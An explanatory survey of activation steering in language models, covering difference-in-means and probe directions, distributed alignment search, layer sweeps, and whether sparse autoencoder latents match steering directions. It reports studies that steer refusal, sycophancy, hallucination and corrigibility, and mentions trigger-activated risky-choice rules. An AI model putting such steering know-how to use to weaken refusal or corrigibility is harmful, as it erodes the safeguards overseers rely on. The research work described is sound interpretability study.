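# Steering a Learned Rule with One Activation Direction, and Whether Sparse Autoencoders Recover That Direction

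## Directions, learned rules and sparse autoencoders

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes long lists of numbers from the input text, then uses them to produce the next word. In steering, researchers change these numbers while the model runs and observe how the output changes. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, which are the fixed numbers that training produced.

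Some of this work looks for a single direction in a model's internal activations that switches a learned rule on or off, or swaps it for another. The rule might be to answer with the opposite of a word, or to choose risky options whenever a certain trigger appears. Other work uses sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that break the same activations down into a large set of learned features. If one direction controls a rule, researchers can then ask whether the autoencoder has a feature that matches that direction.

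### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks called layers. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) use Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. Researchers usually number layers from zero, so layer 0 is the first.

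For each token, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) that starts out as an encoding of that token alone. Each block of the model reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. One part of the block, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. Because the blocks only add to the vector, it forms a direct path from the first layer to the last, called the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives the length of the residual stream vector as 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, an older and smaller Google model.

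Information in these models flows only forward through the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with two sentences, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". When the model processes "bar", it cannot access the words that follow, so the activation on "bar" is identical in both sentences. Only activations at later tokens can distinguish the two meanings. Similarly, when a prompt reveals a rule through examples, activations before the first example cannot encode the rule, so a researcher has to choose a token position as well as a layer.

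A direction is a vector of length one, written r here. It has two uses. The dot product r·a measures how far an activation a lies along the direction. Adding a multiple of r moves the activation:

a′ = a + αr

The steering vector is αr, where r is the direction and the number α sets the strength of the push. An edit at layer 12 changes the stream at that point, and every later block computes from the edited version.

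### Why a concept may be a direction

A neuron, a single unit of the network with one number per token, usually responds to several unrelated things rather than standing for one concept. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the usual name for this, polysemanticity, and gives the commonly suspected cause, which is that models represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions.

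The main alternative is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions that may involve many neurons. It grew out of work on word embeddings, where each word has one fixed vector. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so adding the vector from "man" to "woman" to "king" gave a result near "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues and separates a strong form of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). It lists counterexamples to the strong form: some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some arrange the numbers they add along a spiral. The weak form survives, partly because it is so hard to refute. Finding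 a direction for one concept is little evidence about the next, and each new model has its own activation space.

They propose tying every such claim to a specific model, location, definition of the feature and dataset. Their example from Othello, a board game with black and white stones, shows why the definition matters. Researchers trained a small model on records of moves, then tried to read the board from its activations with linear probes, which are classifiers that measure an activation along learned directions. Probes for "black or white" were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The directions were already in the model, but the first probes tested for the wrong concept. A search for a rule could fail in the same way, because the model's version of "give the opposite" may not match the dictionary's.

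The survey also covers a theoretical result by Park and colleagues, who showed that the same geometry can describe both reading a concept along a direction and changing it by adding a vector. The proof applies only to the last layer. In the middle of a network, only an experiment can show whether a direction that a probe uses to read a concept can also steer the model.

An activation of 2,304 numbers can have at most 2,304 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model needs to represent many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model fits in more directions by letting them overlap slightly. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine (the dot product of two vectors of length one) of around 1/√2304, or about 0.02, so they are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts are present on a token, these small overlaps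 rarely add up to much.

This packing does interfere with steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that even when a concept is perfectly linear, the estimated direction can include other factors that happen to occur with the concept in the finite set of examples used to estimate it.

### What makes something a rule

A learned rule is a regularity linking inputs to outputs that a model acquired in training or inferred from its prompt, and that it applies to new inputs. Much of the steering literature is about topics and styles instead. In Jørgensen and Hansen's running example of a topic, the steered model should work baseball into its answer whatever the user asked for. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives an example of a style, pushing the continuation of a modern Chinese story towards classical Chinese.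 In both cases, one can describe the target, such as more baseball or more classical prose, without knowing the input.

A fair test of whether a vector carries a rule needs many inputs with different right answers. "Give the opposite", for example, requires "cold" after "hot" and "short" after "tall", and a vector that merely made "cold" more likely would get only the first right. Preferably, the test also includes a second rule that gives a different answer on the same inputs, such as "Translate into Spanish", which turns "hot" into "caliente".

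One fixed vector could produce a different answer for every input in at least two ways. It might be an offset, like the one between "king" and "queen", if every answer lies at the same displacement from its input. Or it might act as a switch, in which case the vector contains no answer and later layers compute the answer from the input once the vector is present. A switch works only if enough layers remain to compute the answer, which is one reason to expect the choice of layer to matter.

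Models pick up rules in three ways.

- **Pretraining** is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Matching a country to its capital is an example: the text contains many such pairs, and the model can complete "The capital of France is" and the same sentence about Kenya.
- **Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Chat models acquire refusal at this stage: decline harmful requests, answer harmless ones.
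- **Examples in the prompt** can be enough by themselves. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, wet →", a capable model continues with "dry". No weight changes, and the rule lasts only as long as the prompt.

Refusal is a behaviour that is easy to confuse with the rule governing it. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model refuse every request, harmful or harmless. That is a legitimate steering experiment, but success would mean that the model always refuses, whereas the rule it learned is to refuse only some requests. Evidence that a direction produces refusals is therefore weaker than evidence that it controls when the model refuses.

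### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a latent. Researchers train an SAE on a great many activations from one place in one model, without telling it which concepts to look for. It has two halves. The encoder takes the activation a and gives every latent a value:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

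The decoder turns those values back into an approximation of the activation:

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned constants, and f holds one number per latent. There are far more latents than entries in a, and the function σ sets most entries of f to zero. Each column of W_dec is a decoder vector, the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The reconstruction error is a − â.

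Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ · (penalty on f)

The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error. The second rises as more latents become active, and λ sets the relative weight of the two. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the first term prevents the encoder from producing tidy labels that fail to preserve the activation, and the second prevents it from using many small values on every token.

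SAEs differ mainly in the activation function σ and the penalty. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the options. Early SAEs used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values. TopK SAEs keep the K largest values and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and set values below it to zero. Their penalty is L0, the number of active latents. Researchers also report the average L0 as a measure of an SAE's sparsity.

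In a toy example, the activations are pairs of numbers and the SAE has three latents. The encoder uses the same vectors as the decoder, both constants are zero, and σ is a JumpReLU with a threshold of 4.5 for every latent. The activation is a = (3.2, 4.1).

| Latent | Decoder vector | Value before the threshold | Value in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 4.1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.2 | 5.2 |

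Only latent 3 exceeds the threshold. The decoder returns 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16), which leaves an error of (0.08, −0.06) with a squared size of 0.01. With the L0 penalty, the loss is 0.01 + λ. Latents 1 and 2 together could reconstruct the activation exactly, with a loss of 2λ. When λ exceeds 0.01, using latent 3 alone gives a lower loss despite the small error, because it uses one fewer latent.

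Suppose a rule has a steering direction in this space. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8), latent 3 matches it exactly. If training had produced only latents 1 and 2, the same direction would be 0.6 of latent 1 plus 0.8 of latent 2. If the direction is instead (0.8, −0.6), the reconstruction of this activation loses it entirely, because the error (0.08, −0.06) is 0.1 times that direction.

The comparison uses decoder vectors rather than encoder vectors because a vector that is good for detecting a concept need not be a clean copy of it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates. When they steer through an SAE, they set one latent to a chosen value, decode, and add back the original reconstruction error, which preserves whatever the SAE failed to capture.

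### The public suites

Training SAEs for every layer of a model is expensive, so most researchers download a ready-made suite. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind (2024) released the original Gemma Scope in July 2024, and *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) followed that October with SAEs for a model from Meta. Gemma Scope 2 came out on 19 December 2025 and *Qwen-Scope* in May 2026.

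| Suite | Models | Layers covered | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | all | over 30 million across the suite |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, base version | all 32 | 32K or 128K |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | all, with more variants at four depths | 16K to 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | all | 32K to 128K |

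He, Wang and colleagues describe another suite for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3. It covers every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models and layers 0–8 of the 8B model. As of June 2026, they had promised to release the weights but had not yet done so.

The older suites are still in use. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) uses Gemma Scope at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses both Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope.

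Google supplies SAEs for all layers, but supplies those of medium sparsity, with 30–60 active latents per token, at only four depths. Its model card for the 4B chat model, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommends this medium sparsity. In Gemma 3 4B, the four depths are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Danilov and colleagues wanted medium-sparsity SAEs and worked at layers 9, 17 and 22. If a rule in that model steers best at layer 13, only sparser or denser SAEs are available there. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) instead covers every layer of Gemma 3 27B with sparse SAEs, which have 10–20 active latents per token.

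The version of the model an SAE was trained on also matters. Llama Scope was trained on a base model, which has only been pretrained, and so were the SAEs for six of the seven Qwen-Scope models. A rule learned during fine-tuning may depend on activations that were absent from such an SAE's training data. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs for both the base and chat versions of each model. McDougall and colleagues made the chat SAEs by further training the base SAEs on the chat model's own responses.

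### Three questions, in order

1. Does one direction steer the rule? Researchers estimate a candidate, usually by comparing activations with and without the rule, and then check whether intervening along it moves the model's answers to those the rule prescribes, across inputs that need different answers.
2. At which layer does it do so? The residual stream changes from block to block, so researchers repeat the estimate and the intervention at every layer, a procedure known as a layer sweep.
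3. Does the SAE at that layer hold the direction in one latent? If a single latent reproduces the steering effect, this is single-latent recovery. If only a set of latents together reproduces it, the recovery is distributed. If no set does, the SAE has missed the direction.

The order matters, because an SAE can't recover a steering direction that doesn't exist, and the layer determines which SAE to open.

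## Computing a direction and testing whether it controls the rule

To compute a direction, a researcher records two sets of activations at one layer and one token position, usually the last token of the prompt. One set comes from runs in which the model applied the rule, and the other from runs in which it did not. Several methods can turn these sets into a direction, but they optimise different things and can give quite different results.

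### Estimating the direction

The simplest estimate is the difference in means:

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Here μ₁ is the average activation with the rule and μ₀ is the average without it. The two averages are further apart along this direction than along any other, but it doesn't account for how much individual activations vary around them. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, use a paired version. They make two prompts from each question, each ending in a different answer, then subtract one prompt's activation from the other's and average the differences over questions. The subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share.

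A linear probe predicts from an activation whether the model is applying the rule:

P(rule | a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Training chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label, usually with a penalty on the length of w. The direction is w scaled to length one. It is chosen to read the rule from the activation, and it may differ from the direction in which the activation moves when the rule changes. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is rule + topic and the second is topic alone, where the rule is +1 or −1 and the topic varies widely. The difference in means points along (1, 0), because the topic averages out. The probe's direction ends up close to that of (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first leaves exactly the rule. Steering along (1, −1) therefore also changes the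 topic.

A third option is to train the steering vector itself. Gradient descent adjusts only v:

minimise over v: Σ −log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, with a replaced by a + v)

where yᵢ is the answer that the rule prescribes for input xᵢ. This optimises the output directly, so success on the training inputs is hardly surprising. The vector has as many free numbers as the residual stream has dimensions and can fit quirks of the prompts, which makes a test on new inputs essential.

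Distributed alignment search (DAS) also trains on outputs, but it starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm, for instance that the model stores which rule applies and combines that with the input word. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching (copying activations from one run into another) in a transformed set of coordinates. The procedure runs a base prompt and a source prompt, rotates both activations, copies the coordinate that supposedly holds the variable from source to base, rotates back and lets the model finish. If the variable takes up one dimension, this amounts to

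a′ = a_base + (r·a_source − r·a_base) r

and the search is for r. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), training minimises the cross-entropy between the network's output and the output that the hypothesised algorithm would give after the same swap. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) then scores the result by its accuracy on swaps held out from training.

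Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why the rotation matters with a network of two neurons that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. For the input (0, 1), the sum is 0.60, so the answer is "false". If neuron 1 stored the first input, copying its value from a run on (1, 1) should change the answer to "true". The copied value is 0.60, which raises the sum to only 1.54, so the answer is still "false". But the weights only rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. After rotating back, the two coordinates are the inputs themselves, and replacing the first with its value from the (1, 1) run gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "true".

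The same paper shows that a direction can score perfectly even if we misinterpret what it represents. DAS reached 100% accuracy on a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of items matched, and on a language model that had learned whether one word entails another ("dog" entails "mammal"). But closer analysis showed that the language model's variable was just the two word identities stored side by side, and did not encode whether one entailed the other.

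The base and source prompts need to contain different words to distinguish a coordinate that holds the rule from one that holds the answer. Suppose the base asks for the opposite of "hot" and the source asks for the Spanish for "tall". Copying the rule coordinate from the source into the base should change the answer from "cold" to "caliente", whereas copying the answer coordinate would change it to "alto". If both prompts contained the same word, copying either coordinate would produce the same answer, and DAS could return either one.

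### Adding, removing and swapping

A researcher can intervene along the computed direction in three main ways. The table shows each one applied to the activation a = (3.2, 4.1) and the direction r = (0.6, 0.8), for which r·a = 5.2.

| Intervention | Formula | New activation | New coordinate along r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, with α = 2 | a′ = a + αr | (4.4, 5.7) | 7.2 |
| Directional ablation | a′ = a − (r·a)r | (0.08, −0.06) | 0 |
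| Swap, with a source coordinate of 1 | a′ = a + (r·a_source − r·a)r | (0.68, 0.74) | 1 |

Addition shifts every input by the same amount. The other two set the coordinate to a particular value, so the size of the shift depends on the coordinate's original value. A common variant of ablation sets the coordinate to its average over many prompts instead of zero, since the model may never produce a value of zero.

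Addition mainly tests whether a direction is sufficient, meaning that adding it to runs without the rule induces the rule. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary, meaning that removing it from runs with the rule stops the model from applying the rule. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. If the model carries the same information along a second direction, the first may be sufficient without being necessary. Ablation can also break a rule by removing something the rule depends on, even if adding it to other runs wouldn't induce the rule.

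In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) computes a direction for the choice of output language and tests whether it controls that choice in Qwen 3.5 2B (24 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers). Srivastav used principal component analysis to find the 150 directions along which activations vary most, then picked the one that best separated sentences in the two languages. The steering strength α is a multiple of the average gap between the languages.

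Any large enough change to a model's activations could disrupt its output, so the study includes a control that applies the same intervention with a random direction of equal length. At layer 18 of the Qwen model, with α = 5, steering English prompts toward Chinese produced output in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random directions. Steering from Chinese to English left 0.1% Chinese characters, compared with 86.6% for random directions and 89.0% with no steering. The effect in Qwen therefore depends on which direction is used. The control result was less clear in Llama, where random directions in the late layers also made the output drift into another language.

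Ablating the axis in Qwen's early and middle layers left Chinese output at 89.0%. Removal mattered only at the last layer, where Chinese output fell to 17.6% and English took over. The axis is therefore sufficient at layer 18, but there is little sign that it is necessary before the end of the network. Srivastav suggests that the encoding of language is partly redundant, which would also explain why ablation didn't fully suppress Spanish.

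Counting characters can't show whether the content stayed the same when the language changed. Srivastav reports that meaning is preserved, but one of the printed samples contradicts this. The unsteered Qwen model writes in Chinese that Bob Dylan received the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, but when it is steered into English at layer 18, it writes that he never received it.

### What a constant addition can do

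Adding a direction shifts every input equally, so it can't make some changes on its own, such as reversing a rule with two possible answers. If the model answers A when some score is positive and B when it is negative, reversing the rule, say from choosing the safer option to choosing the riskier one, means changing every A to B and every B to A.

Suppose that all the model does after the edit is compute a linear readout, score = w·a. One input scores +2 and another −2. Adding αr changes both scores by the same amount, s = α(w·r):

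+2 becomes 2 + s

−2 becomes −2 + s

Reversing the first answer requires s < −2 and reversing the second requires s > 2, so no s reverses both. A large s only makes the model always answer A or always answer B.

Suppose a later layer multiplies two coordinates, x from the input and k from the rule, to give score = x·k.

| Input coordinate x | Score when k = +1 | Score when k = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | −2 |
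| −2 | −2 | +2 |

Adding −2 along the rule coordinate moves k from +1 to −1 on every input and reverses both answers. The addition is still the same for every input, but the later layer makes its effect depend on the input. Transformers can do this too, because attention multiplies vectors by weights it computes from other vectors, and many MLPs multiply one set of values by another.

After the last block, only a normalisation and a linear readout remain. The normalisation rescales the activation by a positive number, which can't change the sign of the score, so adding the same vector to every activation at that point can't reverse both answers.

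By the same argument, steering a model from English to Chinese doesn't demonstrate that the direction switches a rule. The steering has to raise Chinese tokens relative to English ones on every prompt, and adding a fixed vector before a linear readout can do that if the right Chinese word is already the top candidate among the Chinese ones. A harder test uses inputs on which the new rule requires shifts in opposite directions, such as two-option questions in which the risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B.

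Swapping coordinates between inputs avoids the limit because the shift differs between inputs. Even with a linear readout, giving the +2 input the coordinate of the −2 input reverses the model's answer. But this may show only that the coordinate encodes the answer rather than the rule, a confusion that careful prompt pairs are meant to prevent.

### Readable directions that do not steer

A direction that detects a rule perfectly can fail to control it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented things ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and 50 real ones. They wanted the model to decline to answer when the thing didn't exist. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe and the difference in means both separated invented from real without error. But adding the difference in means to the activations led to fewer refusals and more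 made-up answers. Amplifying an SAE latent that responded to unknown names didn't increase refusals either.

The choice of contrast partly explains this. The difference in means compared invented questions with real ones, rather than refusals with answers. Gemma made up an answer to about 70% of the invented questions, so the average for "invented" came mostly from runs that were already heading for a made-up answer. Steering towards that average could easily produce more made-up answers. Comparing runs that ended in refusal with runs that didn't would give a direction closer to the rule itself.

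A direction taken from the model's output layer, where each token has a vector that promotes it, did partly work. Galeone and colleagues averaged the vectors of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". Adding the result across layers 20–25 cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, with no refusals of real questions. They then rotated this direction by 15 degrees towards a second one, built from refusal openings such as "No" and "cannot". On a harder set of questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obvious inventions and from 13% to 60% for subtle ones, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. They chose the angle using a trial on 20 invented and 20 real questions, too few to distinguish the effects of 15 and 45 degrees.

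The paper's main measure is the cosine between detection and control, which was −0.06 for the difference in means and 0.12 for the direction built from cautious openings. The second value stays between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, which the paper treats as a small but real regularity. However, the two word lists may explain much of this consistency. Both promote "I" and penalise "The", while one promotes "It" and the other penalises it. If all token vectors were equally long and at right angles to each other, that overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11, though real token vectors don't meet those conditions.

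For comparison, Galeone and colleagues include a behaviour that they could steer with one direction. When asked for JSON, a plain-text data format, Gemma wraps it in code-fence markers. They took the output vector for an opening brace, subtracted the one for the marker, and steered with the result. This removed the wrapping on every query. None of 100 random directions did this, nor did any of 10 directions built from irrelevant pairs of tokens. This is an easy case because every input needs the same shift between the same two tokens. Even here, a direction estimated from activations was almost perpendicular to the one that steered the behaviour.

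*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) finds a related gap on yes/no questions about cause and effect. Its prompts describe worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such questions, across eight models, a probe recovered at least 96.9% of the answers that the prompts support. The models' own answers were right 35.0–52.5% of the time, which is roughly chance.

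To test whether the model uses the information, they took pairs of prompts with cause and effect exchanged and found the main direction along which the activations in a pair differ at layer 27 of Qwen2.5 7B. Ablating this direction reduced the difference between the two output distributions by 96.3%, measured on 30 pairs. Some reduction is expected, because removing the main difference between two activations makes them more alike. Ablating a random direction barely changed the result, while ablating a direction computed the same way from nonsense prompts reduced the difference by 31.7%. This suggests that random directions are a lenient control, and that a direction computed by the same procedure from irrelevant data is a better one.

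Then they tried to change the answers by resetting the coordinate along this direction. Giving every question the average value from commonsense questions moved accuracy from 50.0% to 51.2%, and a much larger push moved it to 48.7%. With 80 questions, they couldn't have detected a change smaller than about ten percentage points, and they describe this as a null result with limited power.

The design made a positive result unlikely anyway. Layer 27 is the model's last block, so only the linear readout follows. Each reset also gave all 80 questions the same target value, which couldn't push towards both the "yes" that 47.5% of them needed and the "no" that the rest needed. The share of "yes" answers is more informative. It rose only from 67.5% to 71.3% under the largest push, so the direction doesn't strongly affect even how often the model answers "yes". Resets at an earlier layer might have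 a different effect because more computation would follow them.

Ding and Zhang also tried changing the activations on 42 questions that the model had answered incorrectly. Adding the average activation difference between these questions and matched ones that the model had answered correctly fixed 19.0%. Inserting the activation from a random question fixed 31.0%, and inserting the one from the matched question fixed 57.1%. After the last block, the output depends only on this activation, so the model gives the answer to the question the activation came from. The 57.1% is therefore the rate at which the matched question's answer was also correct for the original question, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the full activation contains information that one direction lacks.

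### Why the same push has different effects

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a general account of why a readable direction may fail. They measure how strongly the output expresses a concept by the total probability of a list of tokens. For a small push v, the change in that probability is approximately a product of three factors:

change ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(c) × corr(c, Jv)

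J is the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the token scores. c is a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are computed with each token weighted by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push moves the output at all. Later layers are sensitive to few directions, typically between 23 and 47 by the paper's measure, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions. The second, responsiveness, depends only on the prompt. If the concept's tokens have total probability q, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is one half and 0.01 when q is one in ten thousand. So a concept that is very unlikely in the current context hardly responds. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens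 over others.

They tested this on 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, steering with differences in means at 16,000 text passages. The effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low, and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low, than when capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high. When alignment was low, steering could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

Difference-in-means directions had 26.4% more capacity than linear probes and 90.4% more than random directions of equal length. A direction can therefore beat a random control partly because the model is more sensitive to it, whatever it encodes. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the 128 directions with the highest capacity, the median steering score improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what a probe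 learns evidently helps with detection but not with steering. The restricted probes often steered about as well as the difference in means, which needs no training.

The best direction for promoting a given concept in one passage usually had a cosine below 0.2 with the best direction in another, so one fixed vector can't suit every passage when the concept is a topic. Low cosines are harder to interpret for a rule. In the product x·k, the slope of the score with respect to k is x, so the same push along the rule coordinate favours A on one input and B on another, as it should. Measured against a fixed list of tokens, a rule direction would therefore look badly aligned half the time. The relevant measure is alignment with the correct answer under the rule for each input.

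Tan and colleagues had already measured how unevenly steering works in two older models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 sets of two-option questions about traits such as honesty and short-sightedness. For each question, they subtracted the other answer's score from the target answer's score at seven steering strengths, then fitted a line to show how the difference changed with strength. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the target answer. Every set contained questions with negative slopes, and in several sets they made up almost half.

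A vector that merely favours A should produce a share of one half, according to the constant-addition argument. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter marked the target answer, so such a vector would help on half the questions and hurt on the rest. They did find biases of this kind. In some sets, the position of the target answer, or whether it was "Yes" or "No", explained much of the variation between questions, even though the data used to compute the vectors was balanced. In other sets, most of the variation remained unexplained. An average effect can hide these differences between questions, so a flip rate should come with a breakdown by answer position.

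The vectors worked fairly well on prompts with added instructions, though less well than on the original prompts, and less well in Qwen than in Llama. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is an awkward limitation because steering is usually meant to produce behaviour that the model doesn't show by itself.

Some of the unreliability can be predicted from the recorded activations alone, before any steering. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested Llama 2 7B Chat again, on 36 question sets of the same type. Steering was more reliable where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and where the steering direction separated the two groups of activations well. If the differences point in different directions, their average describes few of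 the inputs, and Braun argues that a single linear direction is then too simple for the behaviour.

Braun also estimated vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of training prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same question sets. A low cosine similarity between two estimates therefore doesn't show that either is wrong.

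## Searching the layers for a direction that steers

A researcher can compute a candidate direction for a rule at every layer, but most of these directions steer poorly. A layer sweep tests them all to find where steering works. Because the sweep selects the best of many candidates, the researcher should use separate prompts to compute the directions, choose among them and measure the final result.

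### The sweep as an algorithm

1. Divide the prompts into training, validation and test sets. For a rule about words, put different words in each set.
2. At every layer and each candidate token position, compute a direction from the training prompts.
3. Steer with each direction on the validation prompts at several strengths. Record the fluency of the output and the flip rate, which is the share of inputs on which steering changes the answer from one rule's answer to the other's.
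4. Discard any combination of layer, position and strength that fails a fluency limit.
5. Keep the remaining combination with the highest flip rate.
6. Run that combination once on the test prompts, alongside the unsteered model and random directions of equal length.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, follow this procedure closely. They steered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters towards five behaviours, including hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For two-option questions, they used 300 examples for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. They tried 22 layers at five strengths, for a total of 110 steered runs per behaviour. For free-form answers, another language model scored the behaviour and the fluency, and they kept a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of its 32 validation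 responses were fluent. Without such a limit, strong steering can produce nonsense that the scoring model wrongly labels as hallucination.

Steering strength needs a unit that is comparable across layers, because activations get longer with depth. A vector that is large relative to the activations at layer 5 may be small relative to those at layer 25. Researchers can set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length or as a multiple of the gap between the two group averages. The unit matters less if they search over strengths at each layer, but if they use one fixed strength, the unit can determine which layer appears to steer best.

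*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) treats the token position as a separate choice, because one can read a single token or average over several. This choice mattered a lot in Hundia and colleagues' free-form tests. For hallucination in Gemma 2 9B, the best layer scored 1.00 out of 1 with a vector averaged over all response tokens, 0.91 with one from the end of the prompt, and 0.74 with one from the last response token.

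### The sweep in Contrastive Activation Addition

Many later studies build on Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. For each of seven behaviours, they computed a paired difference in means from two-option questions, using the activation on the answer letter. They added each vector at one layer at a time, with multipliers of +1 and −1. The effect peaked around layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) repeats the layer sweep for refusal and extends it to the 70B model.

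Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer using the same 50 questions per behaviour on which they reported the effect, so the reported effects are probably somewhat too large. The peak's location is more trustworthy, because the effects for seven behaviours, each tested with separate questions, all peaked at similar layers. Even at a good layer, the effect varied by behaviour. At layer 13 of the 13B model, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting changes that humans want to make) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, but adding the sycophancy vector lowered it from 0.63 to 0.60.

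They also point out that using one multiplier throughout could have skewed the choice of layer, since different layers may need different strengths.

In a second experiment, they took the vector from layer 13 and added it at other layers. It still worked, and worked better at some earlier layers than at layer 13, but the effect dropped steeply from about layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information. Activations that grow from layer to layer could also explain part of this pattern, because the same vector is then larger relative to the activations at early layers than at late ones. Scaling the vector to each layer's typical activation length would help separate the two explanations.

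### Why very early and very late layers tend to fail

At an early layer, the model may not have computed the rule yet. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the activations don't visibly separate refusals from compliant answers at layer 9, but they do at layer 10. Before layer 10, the average difference between the two groups mostly reflects the words in the prompts. The layer-13 vector worked at some earlier layers, so the problem is partly in estimating a vector from early activations rather than in adding one early. But a vector added very early also has to persist through many blocks to reach the ones that use it.

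At a late layer, the rule may be easy to read, but few blocks remain to use it. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested steering at all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, a model that accepts text, audio and images. They steered its text towards joy, anger or sadness and scored 16,800 responses with a separate emotion classifier. The effect was near zero at layers 0–5 and 25–27, and it peaked between layers 17 and 20 for each emotion.

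To explain why steering failed at late layers, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to an intermediate activation to show which tokens rank highest at that point. Up to layer 22, the word for the target emotion typically ranked in the tens of thousands. At layer 23, it jumped to first or second place. They conclude that the choice of word is fixed by then, so steering at a later layer can't change it.

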